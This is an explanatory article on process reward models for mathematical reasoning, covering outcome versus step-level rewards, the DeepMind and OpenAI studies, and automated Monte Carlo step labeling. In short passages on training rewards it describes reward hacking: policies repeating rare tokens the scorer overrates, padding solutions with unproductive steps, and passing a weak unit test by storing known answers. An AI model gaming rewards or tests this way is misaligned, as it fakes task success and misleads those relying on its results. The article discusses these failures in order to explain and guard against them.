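# Process reward models: from step-level supervision to reported abandonment

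## Outcome rewards, process rewards and how they are used

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's written reasoning. The usual alternative is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a long solution, and where a computer can easily check the final answer but not the steps before it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems and gave the field much of its vocabulary. Over the next two years, several groups reported strong results with step scores. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts while building the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. How much that counts against PRMs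 depends on which methods are compared and what the scores are used for.

### How a reward changes what a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it assigns a probability to every possible choice, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so solutions to the same problem can differ between tries. The text before the final answer is called the chain of thought.

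Scoring steps requires deciding where each one ends, and by convention line breaks mark the boundaries. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on a new line. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the text at blank lines. Neither rule guarantees that a step contains exactly one inference.

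Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities with the help of a reward, a number that rates each solution. The model under training goes by the name of policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the procedure for reasoning models to a short cycle: sample several answers to many questions, adjust the model's parameters towards the correct ones, and go round again with the same questions. In its simplest form the adjustment is

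$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a sampled solution, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ generates that solution. Moving the parameters along the gradient makes $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better $y$ did than some baseline, so the update makes $y$ more likely when $A$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

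Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average, 0.25, can serve as the baseline. The right solution then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

Training on outcome rewards scales the update for a whole solution by a single number, the advantage. If a ten-line solution has an arithmetic slip in line seven and ends in a wrong answer, the update makes all ten lines less likely, including the six sound ones before the slip. Working out which parts of a solution caused its success or failure is called credit assignment. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the subject, Zhang (2026) calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. It works because sound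 lines appear more often in solutions that succeed, so over enough samples the combined updates tend to make those lines more likely. Credit assignment is harder for longer solutions. According to Zhang, DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and all of those tokens share one bit of feedback.

### Three sources of reward

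The simplest source of reward is a rule-checked outcome reward, where a program compares the final answer with a reference or runs tests. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the primes below 20 and writes its answer in a marked box. The program extracts 77, finds that it matches the reference, and returns a reward of 1. When the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the model's code on three inputs with known outputs and returns 1 if all three match. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

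The rule needs a reference answer or a set of tests, which a training set has but a new problem usually lacks. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that scores a whole solution without them. It is trained on solutions labeled by whether the final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, had a program grade the answers, and trained a language model to predict the grade. Their ORM makes a prediction after every token, and the training target is the same for every token in a solution. They used the prediction after the last token as the score. "Outcome" therefore describes where the labels come from, and an ORM can also produce a score halfway through a solution.

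A PRM differs from an outcome reward model mainly in its labels, which mark whether each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, with labeling stopping at the first negative step. Later groups estimated labels automatically by completing the solution several times from a given step and counting how many completions reached the right answer. In either case, training is ordinary classification. If the model assigns probability $p$ to "correct", the loss is $-\log p$ when the label is "correct" and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is not.

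In Uesato and colleagues' setup, the ORM's score midway through a solution estimates the chance that the attempt will end in the right answer, while the PRM's score estimates the chance that every step so far is correct. A step that only restates the problem is correct but brings the solution no closer to the answer, and a sign error may not affect the final answer if a later error cancels it.

"Outcome or process" is thus one distinction, about how much of the solution a reward covers. "Rule or learned model" is another, about what computes it. All four combinations exist:

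| | A program computes the score | A learned model computes the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Final result only** | Answer matching, unit tests | ORM; learned checker of whether two answers mean the same |
| **Each step** | Solver or specification check applied to each action | PRM |

People tend to forget the lower left cell. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) fills it with a task solver, a program that the training system can query at any intermediate state to score the next action. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat (2026) uses a program to test every intermediate output against a declared specification. Bhat distinguishes such checks, which extend reward verification to the step level, from PRMs, which extend reward modelling to that level. Bhat works for the company behind the method and has an interest in this distinction, but it is sound. Both papers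 accept that their methods require steps that a program can check. Most lines of informal mathematical prose can't be checked this way.

Much of the dispute over PRMs involves comparing answer matching (the upper left cell) with a learned step scorer (the lower right). The two differ both in whether they score final answers or steps and in whether they use a learned model, so if the step scorer does worse, either difference may be the cause.

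Checking only the final answer can miss flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right result. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for answer checkers, points out that both rule-based and learned checkers accept such solutions. A trace error is a faulty step in a solution whose final answer is correct.

### Choosing among finished samples

Best-of-N uses a scorer without changing the policy. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, and the one the scorer rates highest becomes the answer. Lightman and colleagues used values of N up to 1,860. The standard baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. It needs no scorer, but the answers must be short and uniform enough for a program to tell when two are the same.

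Best-of-N and majority voting can be combined into a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer. If three solutions reach 14 with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and one reaches 12 with a score of 0.9, best-of-N returns 12, but the weighted vote returns 14 because its scores total 1.1. Uesato and colleagues found the weighted vote better by about one percentage point or slightly more, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from it.

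A scorer can also steer a solution while the policy is still writing it. In guided search, the policy proposes several next steps, the scorer picks one, and the policy continues from there. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that reranking after each step raised the final-answer error by one to two points compared with scoring whole solutions, even though guided search seems like a natural use for a PRM.

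Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and a PRM supplies a list of them. With step scores $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the two common rules are

$$S_{\text{product}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad\qquad S_{\text{minimum}} = \min_t \, p_t$$

The same PRM, with the same step scores, can favor different solutions depending on how those scores are combined. For example, a ten-step solution might score 0.95 on every step and a three-step solution 0.90 on every step. The product of the scores is 0.60 for the long solution and 0.73 for the short one, so the product rule picks the short one. The minimum rule picks the long one because its lowest score is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the short one.

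If each score is the true probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A solution with ten slightly risky steps can then rightly score lower than one with three slightly riskier steps. But if a PRM never scores a step above 0.95, even "2 + 2 = 4", the product penalizes long solutions just for their length. The minimum treats a solution as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, an image that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses. It avoids the length penalty but treats one doubtful step the same as five equally doubtful ones. Where the label after each step already covers all the steps so far, as in the work of Uesato and colleagues, the last score is an estimate for the whole solution, and a product would count the early steps repeatedly.

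In practice, the choice of how to combine step scores has mattered less than the arithmetic suggests. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of their test problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum when they counted neutral steps as correct, and 77.4% and 77.8% when they counted them as incorrect. On the 500-problem test, the larger gap is three problems. Lee and colleagues also found only marginal differences between the minimum, the product, the average and the last score. These results may not carry over to much longer reasoning. At 0.99 per step, the product is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.13 after two hundred, and Lee and colleagues argue from theory and experiment that combining step scores compounds the scorer's errors as the text grows.

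### Supplying the training reward

The score can also be used to train the policy. Uesato and colleagues did this with all three sources of reward, alternating between selecting good solutions and fine-tuning the policy on them. One version kept solutions whose final answer was right, and another kept the solution with the highest ORM score. In the PRM version, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of training. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and measured only how well a scorer chose among its samples.

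A scorer's mistakes do more harm in training than in best-of-N selection because training changes the policy in response to them. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains an odd phrase to which the scorer wrongly gives a near-perfect mark. Best-of-16 will encounter the phrase about once in 600 problems, and each time it will affect only that one answer. A training run that samples 16 solutions to each of 1,000 problems will encounter it once or twice in the first pass. The update then makes the phrase more likely, so it appears more often and earns more reward in the next pass. The policy also drifts towards text unlike the scorer's training data, where the scores are less reliable. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N does, and that with learned scorers the training reward typically keeps rising while the quality of the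 output peaks and then declines.

Selection is also vulnerable to a reward model's errors, though less so than training. On the easiest fifth of their problems, the accuracy of Lightman and colleagues' ORM fell slightly as the number of samples grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly. The accuracy of their PRM held steady on the same samples.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens because an accident of the reward model's training gives those tokens a high score. Step scorers can be hacked in a different way if the training reward is the sum of the step scores, because a policy can then raise its reward by padding its solution with steps that are true but don't advance it. Such steps are easy to produce. In the first phase of their data collection, Lightman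 and colleagues found that solutions often got stuck in endless runs of reasonable, neutral steps that made little progress.

A rule-checked reward leaves fewer such openings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by a program wherever possible, because a learned reward model is only an approximation and the policy can find its flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that outcome rewards are hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy. The Fibonacci test shows why that condition matters, since it tries only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and a function that stores those three answers would earn the full reward.

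## The first experiments with human step labels, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 and 2023, two teams paid people to mark the mistakes in model-written solutions line by line. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that these step labels made little difference to how often a model reached the right answer, whereas Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a scorer trained on step labels picked out right answers clearly more often than one trained on outcomes. However, the OpenAI team used harder problems and about eighty times as many labels, and it never trained a policy on the scores.

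### Grade-school problems at DeepMind

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can grade them by comparing strings. They trained on 7,118 problems and tested on 1,319. All their policies started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, either the base model prompted with five worked examples or a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. They count imitation as process-based feedback because the policy learns from every line a person wrote.

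To get step labels, the team showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it stated something false or had to be undone to reach the right solution. The team labeled all steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The team had picked problems on which the imitation-trained policy's majority vote was wrong, so the annotators worked on hard cases.

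This was too little data to train a PRM from scratch, so the team fine-tuned the finished ORM, using one-twentieth of the learning rate from the ORM's own training. The two scorers would therefore be expected to behave similarly.

Uesato and colleagues trained policies with expert iteration, which alternates between selecting good solutions and fine-tuning on them. They ran five rounds and kept the one with the lowest final-answer test error, so the figures for the trained policies are slightly optimistic. Raters then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for each of ten setups. The trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one faulty step. In the table, each trace error is followed by a range, from the share of solutions that both raters faulted to the share that at least one rater faulted.

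| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM selection only | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
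| Imitation, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Imitation, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then ORM selection | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM selection | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Training only on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as training on written solutions. With majority voting, the policy trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and the policy trained to imitate written solutions got 22.3% wrong. A final answer requires one to four tokens of human labeling per problem, while a written solution requires hundreds.

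The reasoning differed more, with trace error rates of 19.8% and 11.4%. Some of these errors are little more than garbled English. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly multiplied six masks by two to get 12, but its stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day".

The paper mainly contrasts a trace error of 12.4%, the best for a policy trained on final answers alone, with 3.8% for the policy trained with the PRM. But the reward was not the only difference, because the PRM-trained policy had also learned from human-written solutions. A closer comparison is the policy that first imitated human-written solutions and then trained on final answers. With ORM selection, its trace error was 3.7%, about the same as the PRM-trained policy's. The experiment is decent evidence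 that human-written solutions or a learned scorer help keep the steps sound, but weak evidence that training on final answers makes them less sound. Adding such training to the imitation-trained policy raised the trace error from 11.4% to 12.1% under majority voting, a difference that Uesato and colleagues call statistically insignificant, and lowered it from 4.4% to 3.7% with ORM selection.

The trace figures are also very noisy, and the ranges behind 12.4% and 3.8% overlap. Raters agreed on 87% of the solutions, but they approved of most of them, and at those rates two people judging at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For locating the first error in the training solutions, it was 0.915. The paper's explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains one clear-cut mistake,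 while faults in a solution with a right answer are subtler. The paper also prints five "faulty" solutions as random examples and considers one of them correct, because the rater had objected to a blank line.

### Why the outcome model did as well

The final-answer error was 12.7% after training with the ORM and 12.9% after training with the PRM when the scorer was also used at test time. When the policies wrote a single solution, always taking the most probable token, the error was 31.2% after ORM training, 34.4% after PRM training and 35.0% after training on final answers. PRM training thus improved on final-answer training by only 0.6 points. With majority voting, however, both scorer-trained policies beat the one trained on final answers by more than two points.

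The two training runs also searched differently, with ORM training ranking whole solutions and PRM training selecting one step at a time. In a separate test of step-by-step selection, the first author read through the failures and found that all 96 candidates for a step often contained exactly the same mistake, so no scorer could have picked a correct one. Whole solutions vary more, so the PRM might have done better in training if it had ranked whole solutions too.

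The paper attributes the tie to the ORM having learned something close to step checking. It compares the ORM's prediction after each step with both kinds of label, on 162 solutions that annotators had marked up with extra care. The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

This is partly due to how the labels work. In the earlier example of a ten-line solution with a slip in line seven and a wrong final answer, the outcome label is "incorrect" on all ten lines, while the step label is "correct" on the first six. Nothing in line three shows any sign of the later slip, so the best prediction at that point may well be that the solution will come out right, which agrees with the step label but not the outcome label.

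This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held on the last line alone, where the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing sound steps is easier for a language model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. In grade-school arithmetic, mistakes rarely cancel out, so an error in a step is good evidence of a wrong answer, and a model that learns to spot errors will predict outcomes well. Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting this in other fields. Where faulty reasoning often leads to the rewarded result, outcome labels would train an ORM to accept it.

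Human step labels worked better than one automatic substitute. When the team instead labeled steps with an earlier method, which matches the intermediate numbers in a solution as strings, the final-answer error was 15.9%, worse than with either the PRM or the ORM. PRM scores also helped the system choose which questions to decline. When it withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, the error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, a fivefold reduction, compared with a threefold reduction for the policy trained only on final answers.

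None of the methods generalized well to harder problems. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, every model the team tested got between 60% and 70% wrong, and no kind of supervision was clearly better than the others.

### Competition problems at OpenAI

Lightman and colleagues worked on MATH, whose problems range from high-school coursework to American mathematics competitions. They built their policy and large scorers from GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

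In one labeled solution from the released data, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Its first two steps stated the goal and proposed factoring both numbers. The labeler rated both neutral because they were not wrong but made no progress. In the third step, the model wrote that 200,000 equals $2^5 \cdot 10^4$, which is actually 320,000. The labeler marked this step negative and rated four alternative versions of it, but did not label the remaining 13 steps, which led to the wrong answer 320,000. The labeling took just over four and a half minutes.

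Stopping at the first error kept the comparison with outcome labels simple. If every step of a solution is right, both kinds of label carry the same information. If the solution is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, but only step labels show where the first one is. Lightman and colleagues add that step labels take little extra work, since on hard problems a person judging a whole solution must look for an error anyway. The rule assumes that no later step repairs the error.

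The scale of the labeling was new. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk to OpenAI's online forum, Lightman (2023) put the total at a million labels on 100,000 solutions. The team excluded labels from quality checks and unfinished work and trained on the remaining 800,000 or so, which cover about 75,000 solutions. OpenAI released the collection as PRM800K.

Labels on obviously wrong solutions do little to improve a PRM, so the team mostly selected convincing wrong answers for labeling. These were solutions that failed the answer check but got a high score from the best PRM so far. The team used the new labels to train a better PRM, which then helped choose the next batch. A "convincing" solution only had to score high relative to the others available, and the one that ended in 320,000 had a score of about 0.01.

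PRM800K also led to a new test set for the field. MATH comes with 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. Lightman and colleagues worried about overfitting to the 7,500, so they moved 4,500 test problems into their training set and kept 500, drawn at random, for evaluation. Other groups adopted these 500 problems under the name MATH-500.

Lightman reports that the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of these 500 problems (391), compared with 72.4% (362) for the ORM and 69.6% (348) for majority voting, which needs no scorer. Each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so the PRM's lead of 29 problems over the ORM is fairly solid, but the ORM's lead of 14 over majority voting is less so. The team had the resources to run the experiment only once.

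Lightman says the PRM could find the one correct solution to a hard, algebra-heavy trigonometry problem when 99 others might each contain a small mistake. Giving the policy tools such as a calculator had not pushed the result above 78%, partly because the PRM already caught the arithmetic errors. If so, some of the PRM's advantage depended on the policy making many small mistakes, and a policy that made fewer would give it fewer errors to catch.

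MATH problems circulate online, and GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them. Lightman and colleagues therefore also tested the reward models on about 230 questions from recent Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. With 100 samples per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three Advanced Placement exams, by 11 points in calculus, and its overall lead over majority voting came from the AMC.

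### Separating the causes

The 5.8-point gap between the PRM and the ORM on MATH does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models were trained on different solutions. The ORM was trained on 100 ordinary samples for each of 12,000 problems, or 1.2 million solutions. The PRM was trained on 75,000, most of them selected for being convincing but wrong. Training the ORM on those 75,000 would not have been fair either, since most would have been labeled "wrong". Lightman and colleagues tried adding ordinary samples to them and saw no improvement in the ORM.

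To get a fair comparison, they repeated the experiment with much smaller models and let the large PRM stand in for the human labelers. Three small scorers learned from the same solutions:

- The step-trained scorer received the large PRM's verdict on every step.
- The verdict-trained scorer received a single label per solution, "correct" if the large PRM found no faulty step in it.
- The answer-trained scorer also received a single label per solution, from a check of the final answer.

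The step-trained scorer did best at every amount of data, and the verdict-trained scorer beat the answer-trained one. The verdict-trained scorer's lead reflects errors in the reasoning traces, most of which the large PRM filters out. The remaining gap between the step-trained and verdict-trained scorers must come from knowing where the errors are, since the same model labeled the data for both. Lightman thinks much more data might close that gap and asks whether an ORM with unlimited data would match a PRM, but the team did not test this.

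The small scorers learned from a much larger model, which is a weakness of the design. Some of the difference between the step-trained scorer and the answer-trained one may come from GPT-4's knowledge of mathematics, which answer checking doesn't pass on. The comparison between step verdicts and whole-solution verdicts is safer, because both draw on that knowledge. The step labels also all came from a single model, which made them more consistent than human labels.

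The team used the same small models to measure how much it helps to train on convincing wrong answers. A PRM selected these answers from a large pool of solutions, and the scorer trained on this selection needed about 2.6 times less data than one trained on ordinary samples to reach the same accuracy. In the talk, Lightman called the result "a little bit better, but not a lot better". The 2.6 figure comes from a simpler procedure than the one that produced PRM800K, because the selecting PRM stayed the same throughout the test. When the team retrained it between batches, as in the large run, the process became unstable and they could not find out why.

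### Reconciling the two studies

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with DeepMind to the amount of step labeling. In their small-scale results, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision perform about equally well. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions to train their PRM, while their ORM trained on close to 700,000 solutions (96 samples for each of some 7,000 problems). With more step labels, the PRM outperforms the ORM, even when they are judged only on final answers.

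The explanation fits the numbers, but neither team tested it directly, for example by collecting eighty times as many labels for GSM8K. Other differences could also have contributed. The DeepMind PRM began as a copy of the ORM, and the ORM already chose the right answer about 85% of the time on GSM8K, which left less room for improvement than on MATH. An ORM may also learn to check steps without step labels more easily on short arithmetic problems than on competition mathematics.

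Only DeepMind tried step scores as a training reward, so the studies can't conflict over whether they make a good one. In the talk, Lightman was clear that OpenAI's labels had trained only scorers, and that using them to train a better problem solver was an open question. OpenAI's announcement of its paper, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), could easily leave readers thinking that GPT-4 had learned to solve problems from step rewards, because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and adds that the method directly trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse.

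Only one policy in the two studies was trained on PRM scores, and it did about as well as the policy trained on ORM scores. As evidence about capability, the OpenAI result covers only choosing among finished solutions. Both papers also make a safety argument for process supervision that doesn't depend on these accuracy figures.

### The quality of the PRM800K labels

OpenAI screened its labelers by having each rate the same 30 questions, and it checked their work by including solutions with known labels in every later batch. Even so, in a 2024 report on a mathematics model, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K were wrong.

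The 20% figure has little support. It comes up in passing, in a discussion of unreliable rewards, and its only source is a footnote linking to a comment under issue 12 on the dataset's GitHub page. A public index, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, lists issue 12 as "Question about the correctness of step-level rating". A user opened it, and it closed after three comments. Another user had already asked about incorrect training data in issue 9. DeepSeek's researchers don't explain who checked the labels, how many they checked, or whether they counted a disagreement between "neutral" and "positive" as an error. Users clearly found questionable labels, but 20% is a rough estimate at best.

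How much such errors matter depends on the kind of scorer. Lee and colleagues flipped PRM800K labels at random, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. A PRM that outputs its scores directly was highly sensitive to the flips, while one that writes a critique before its verdict was less affected. Random flips only roughly imitate human mistakes, which probably cluster on the subtle steps, and they were added to whatever errors the dataset already had. In the OpenAI experiment, wrong labels most likely made the PRM worse, so they give little reason to doubt its lead over the ORM.

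More checking would have added to the cost of an already expensive dataset. Labeling 100,000 solutions takes about 7,700 hours if the solution that ended in 320,000 was typical. Lightman told the forum that the cost of human labels grows in proportion to their number, and that OpenAI was looking into whether GPT-4 could rate the steps instead. The results were inconclusive. The base model often called obvious mathematical errors correct.

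## Step labels from sampled completions, and the gains reported with them, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's step labels took thousands of hours of human work. By the end of 2023, a group that included DeepSeek researchers had replaced the labelers with a language model. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model finish a partial solution several times and labeled the latest step by how many of the completions reached the right answer. Over the next year, other groups found more efficient ways to produce such labels and used them to choose among solutions, to guide a search and to train policies. Scorers trained on these labels usually beat outcome-trained ones, often by only one to four percentage points. Neither of the two studies that trained policies ran its main reinforcement learning algorithm with plain answer checking as the reward, a comparison that matters a lot in hindsight.

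### Labeling a step by what follows it

The method needs a problem with a known answer and a solution cut into steps. For each step, a model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and writes $N$ different continuations to the end. A program then compares the $N$ final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the reference answer $a^*$. The team proposed two ways of turning the result into a label for step $i$, hard estimation and soft estimation:

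$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Estimating a quantity by random sampling is known as a Monte Carlo method, so these are Monte Carlo labels. The team used $N = 8$. Suppose that 6, 2 and 0 of the eight completions succeed after the first three steps of a solution:

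| Completions start after | Successes | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label drops sharply at step 2, while the hard label stays at 1 until step 3. The counts don't show what happened in step 2. It may contain a mistake that the completer corrected twice, or it may be correct but lead into a harder calculation. OpenAI's labelers would have marked a mistake as negative and a correct step as positive or neutral.

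A soft label estimates a step's value, which is the probability that a given policy reaches the right answer from that step. *Math-Shepherd* accordingly defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Value depends on which policy completes the solution, so a stronger policy can give the same step a higher label.

A soft label estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, which is also what an ORM estimates partway through a solution. An ORM's training label after step 3 is the result of a single completion, the one the policy went on to write. A soft label averages eight results, so it is less noisy. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) state a theorem that a verifier trained on final outcomes gives each partial solution a score that approximates its chance of ending in the right answer. A PRM trained on soft labels is therefore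 in some ways closer to a well-supervised ORM than to OpenAI's PRM.

Hard labels distort a step's value. If each completion succeeds with probability $v$, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds, which gives the step a label of 1, is $1-(1-v)^8$. That is 0.90 for a step with a value of 0.25 and almost exactly 1 for a step with a value of 0.75. For a correct step on a difficult problem with a value of 0.1, it is only 0.57, so 43% of such steps are labeled 0. More completions would mislabel fewer correct steps but more faulty ones, because a single lucky completion is enough to label a faulty step 1.

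The team saw signs of the second problem when it hand-labeled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and $N = 4$, 86% of the hard labels were correct. As $N$ grew, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well, and the team used hard labels because they worked with an ordinary language-model training pipeline without changes.

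The 86% comes from a small sample of grade-school arithmetic, where a completer rarely fails after a sound step. It is weak evidence about competition problems, and Qwen's researchers later found Monte Carlo labels much less reliable for locating errors. On the same 160 steps, a completer that had not trained on the sample's questions produced markedly worse labels, and the team concluded that completers should see the questions in advance. But a model that has practiced on a question may also reach the correct answer from a faulty step.

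### The price of a label, and a binary search for the first error

At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions, or 72 if the program skips the last step, where the answer is already known. Completions from early steps are nearly as long as a full solution. If all steps have the same length, these completions contain 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 steps, 36 times as much text as the solution itself. For a twenty-step solution the figure is 1,520 steps, or 76 times as much. The amount of generated text thus grows roughly with the square of the solution's length. *Math-Shepherd* labeled about 440,000 fairly short solutions this way and listed the computing cost as a limitation, though it expected human labeling to cost far more.

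Lu and colleagues counted the tokens a model had to process, as input or output, to label one solution. Monte Carlo labeling took 2,808 tokens for GSM8K solutions, which averaged 126 tokens, and 21,626 for MATH solutions, which averaged 272.

One alternative to Monte Carlo labeling needs only one reading of each solution. It trains a verifier on final outcomes and records the verifier's confidence after every step. If the confidence falls by half or more from one step to the next, it labels the new step and all later ones as wrong. Scorers trained on the two kinds of label performed similarly when choosing among five candidate solutions. On MATH problems with the Mixtral model as the policy, accuracy was 12.5% with the confidence-based labels and 12.2% with Monte Carlo labels. With the stronger Qwen-72B, it was 37.1% and 36.9%, both below the 40.1% from majority voting.

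Another way to use fewer completions is to label only some of the steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that looks only for the first error in a solution. The Google team adopted OpenAI's argument that labels up to the first error are enough to train a PRM.

OmegaPRM starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and has the completer continue from the middle. If at least one of eight completions succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the remaining stretch until only one step is left. In the team's illustration, a quarter of the completions succeed after step 4, half after step 6 and none after step 7, so three checks place the first error in step 7.

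For a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ completions per check, the number of completions falls from about $kM$ to about $k \log_2 M$. With eight completions per check, a ten-step solution needs at most four checks, or 32 completions instead of 80. The search relies on every check being correct. If the middle of a solution is sound but has a value of only 0.1, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time, and the search will then wrongly identify an earlier sound step as the error. To reduce such errors, the team filtered out questions that were too hard or too easy for its model.

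The algorithm also reuses its completions. Each failed completion is a new wrong solution, and its opening steps already have labels. OmegaPRM stores the completions as a tree of shared beginnings and picks the next one to search partly by the score

$$Q = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{length}/L}$$

where MC is the soft label of the position from which the completion started, and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$ tokens. A failure from a position where seven of eight completions succeed gets a first factor of 0.92, while a failure from a position where only one succeeds gets 0.55. The search therefore favors mistakes that the policy should have been able to avoid, much as OpenAI had favored convincing wrong answers. The second factor discourages very long completions.

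With the same computing budget, the exhaustive method produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of OmegaPRM's labels. They also divided each solution into about sixteen pieces of similar length instead of treating each line as a step, because they hypothesized that a PRM doesn't need each step to be a complete thought.

### Gains in choosing among solutions

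*Math-Shepherd* compared the percentage of MATH-500 problems answered correctly when a PRM, an ORM or majority voting chose the answer from 256 sampled solutions per problem. The results are averaged over three sets of samples. The PRM's score for a solution is the lowest score it gives any step.

| Policy | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | ORM-weighted vote | PRM-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
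| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

On MATH-500, the PRM beat the ORM with every policy, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. On GSM8K its lead was only 0.7 to 1.4 points, although both scorers beat majority voting comfortably there. This fits earlier results, in which DeepMind found a near tie on grade-school problems and OpenAI found a gap on competition problems. But the lead on MATH-500 was smaller than OpenAI's 5.8 points, and with DeepSeek-67B it amounted to eight or nine problems out of 500.

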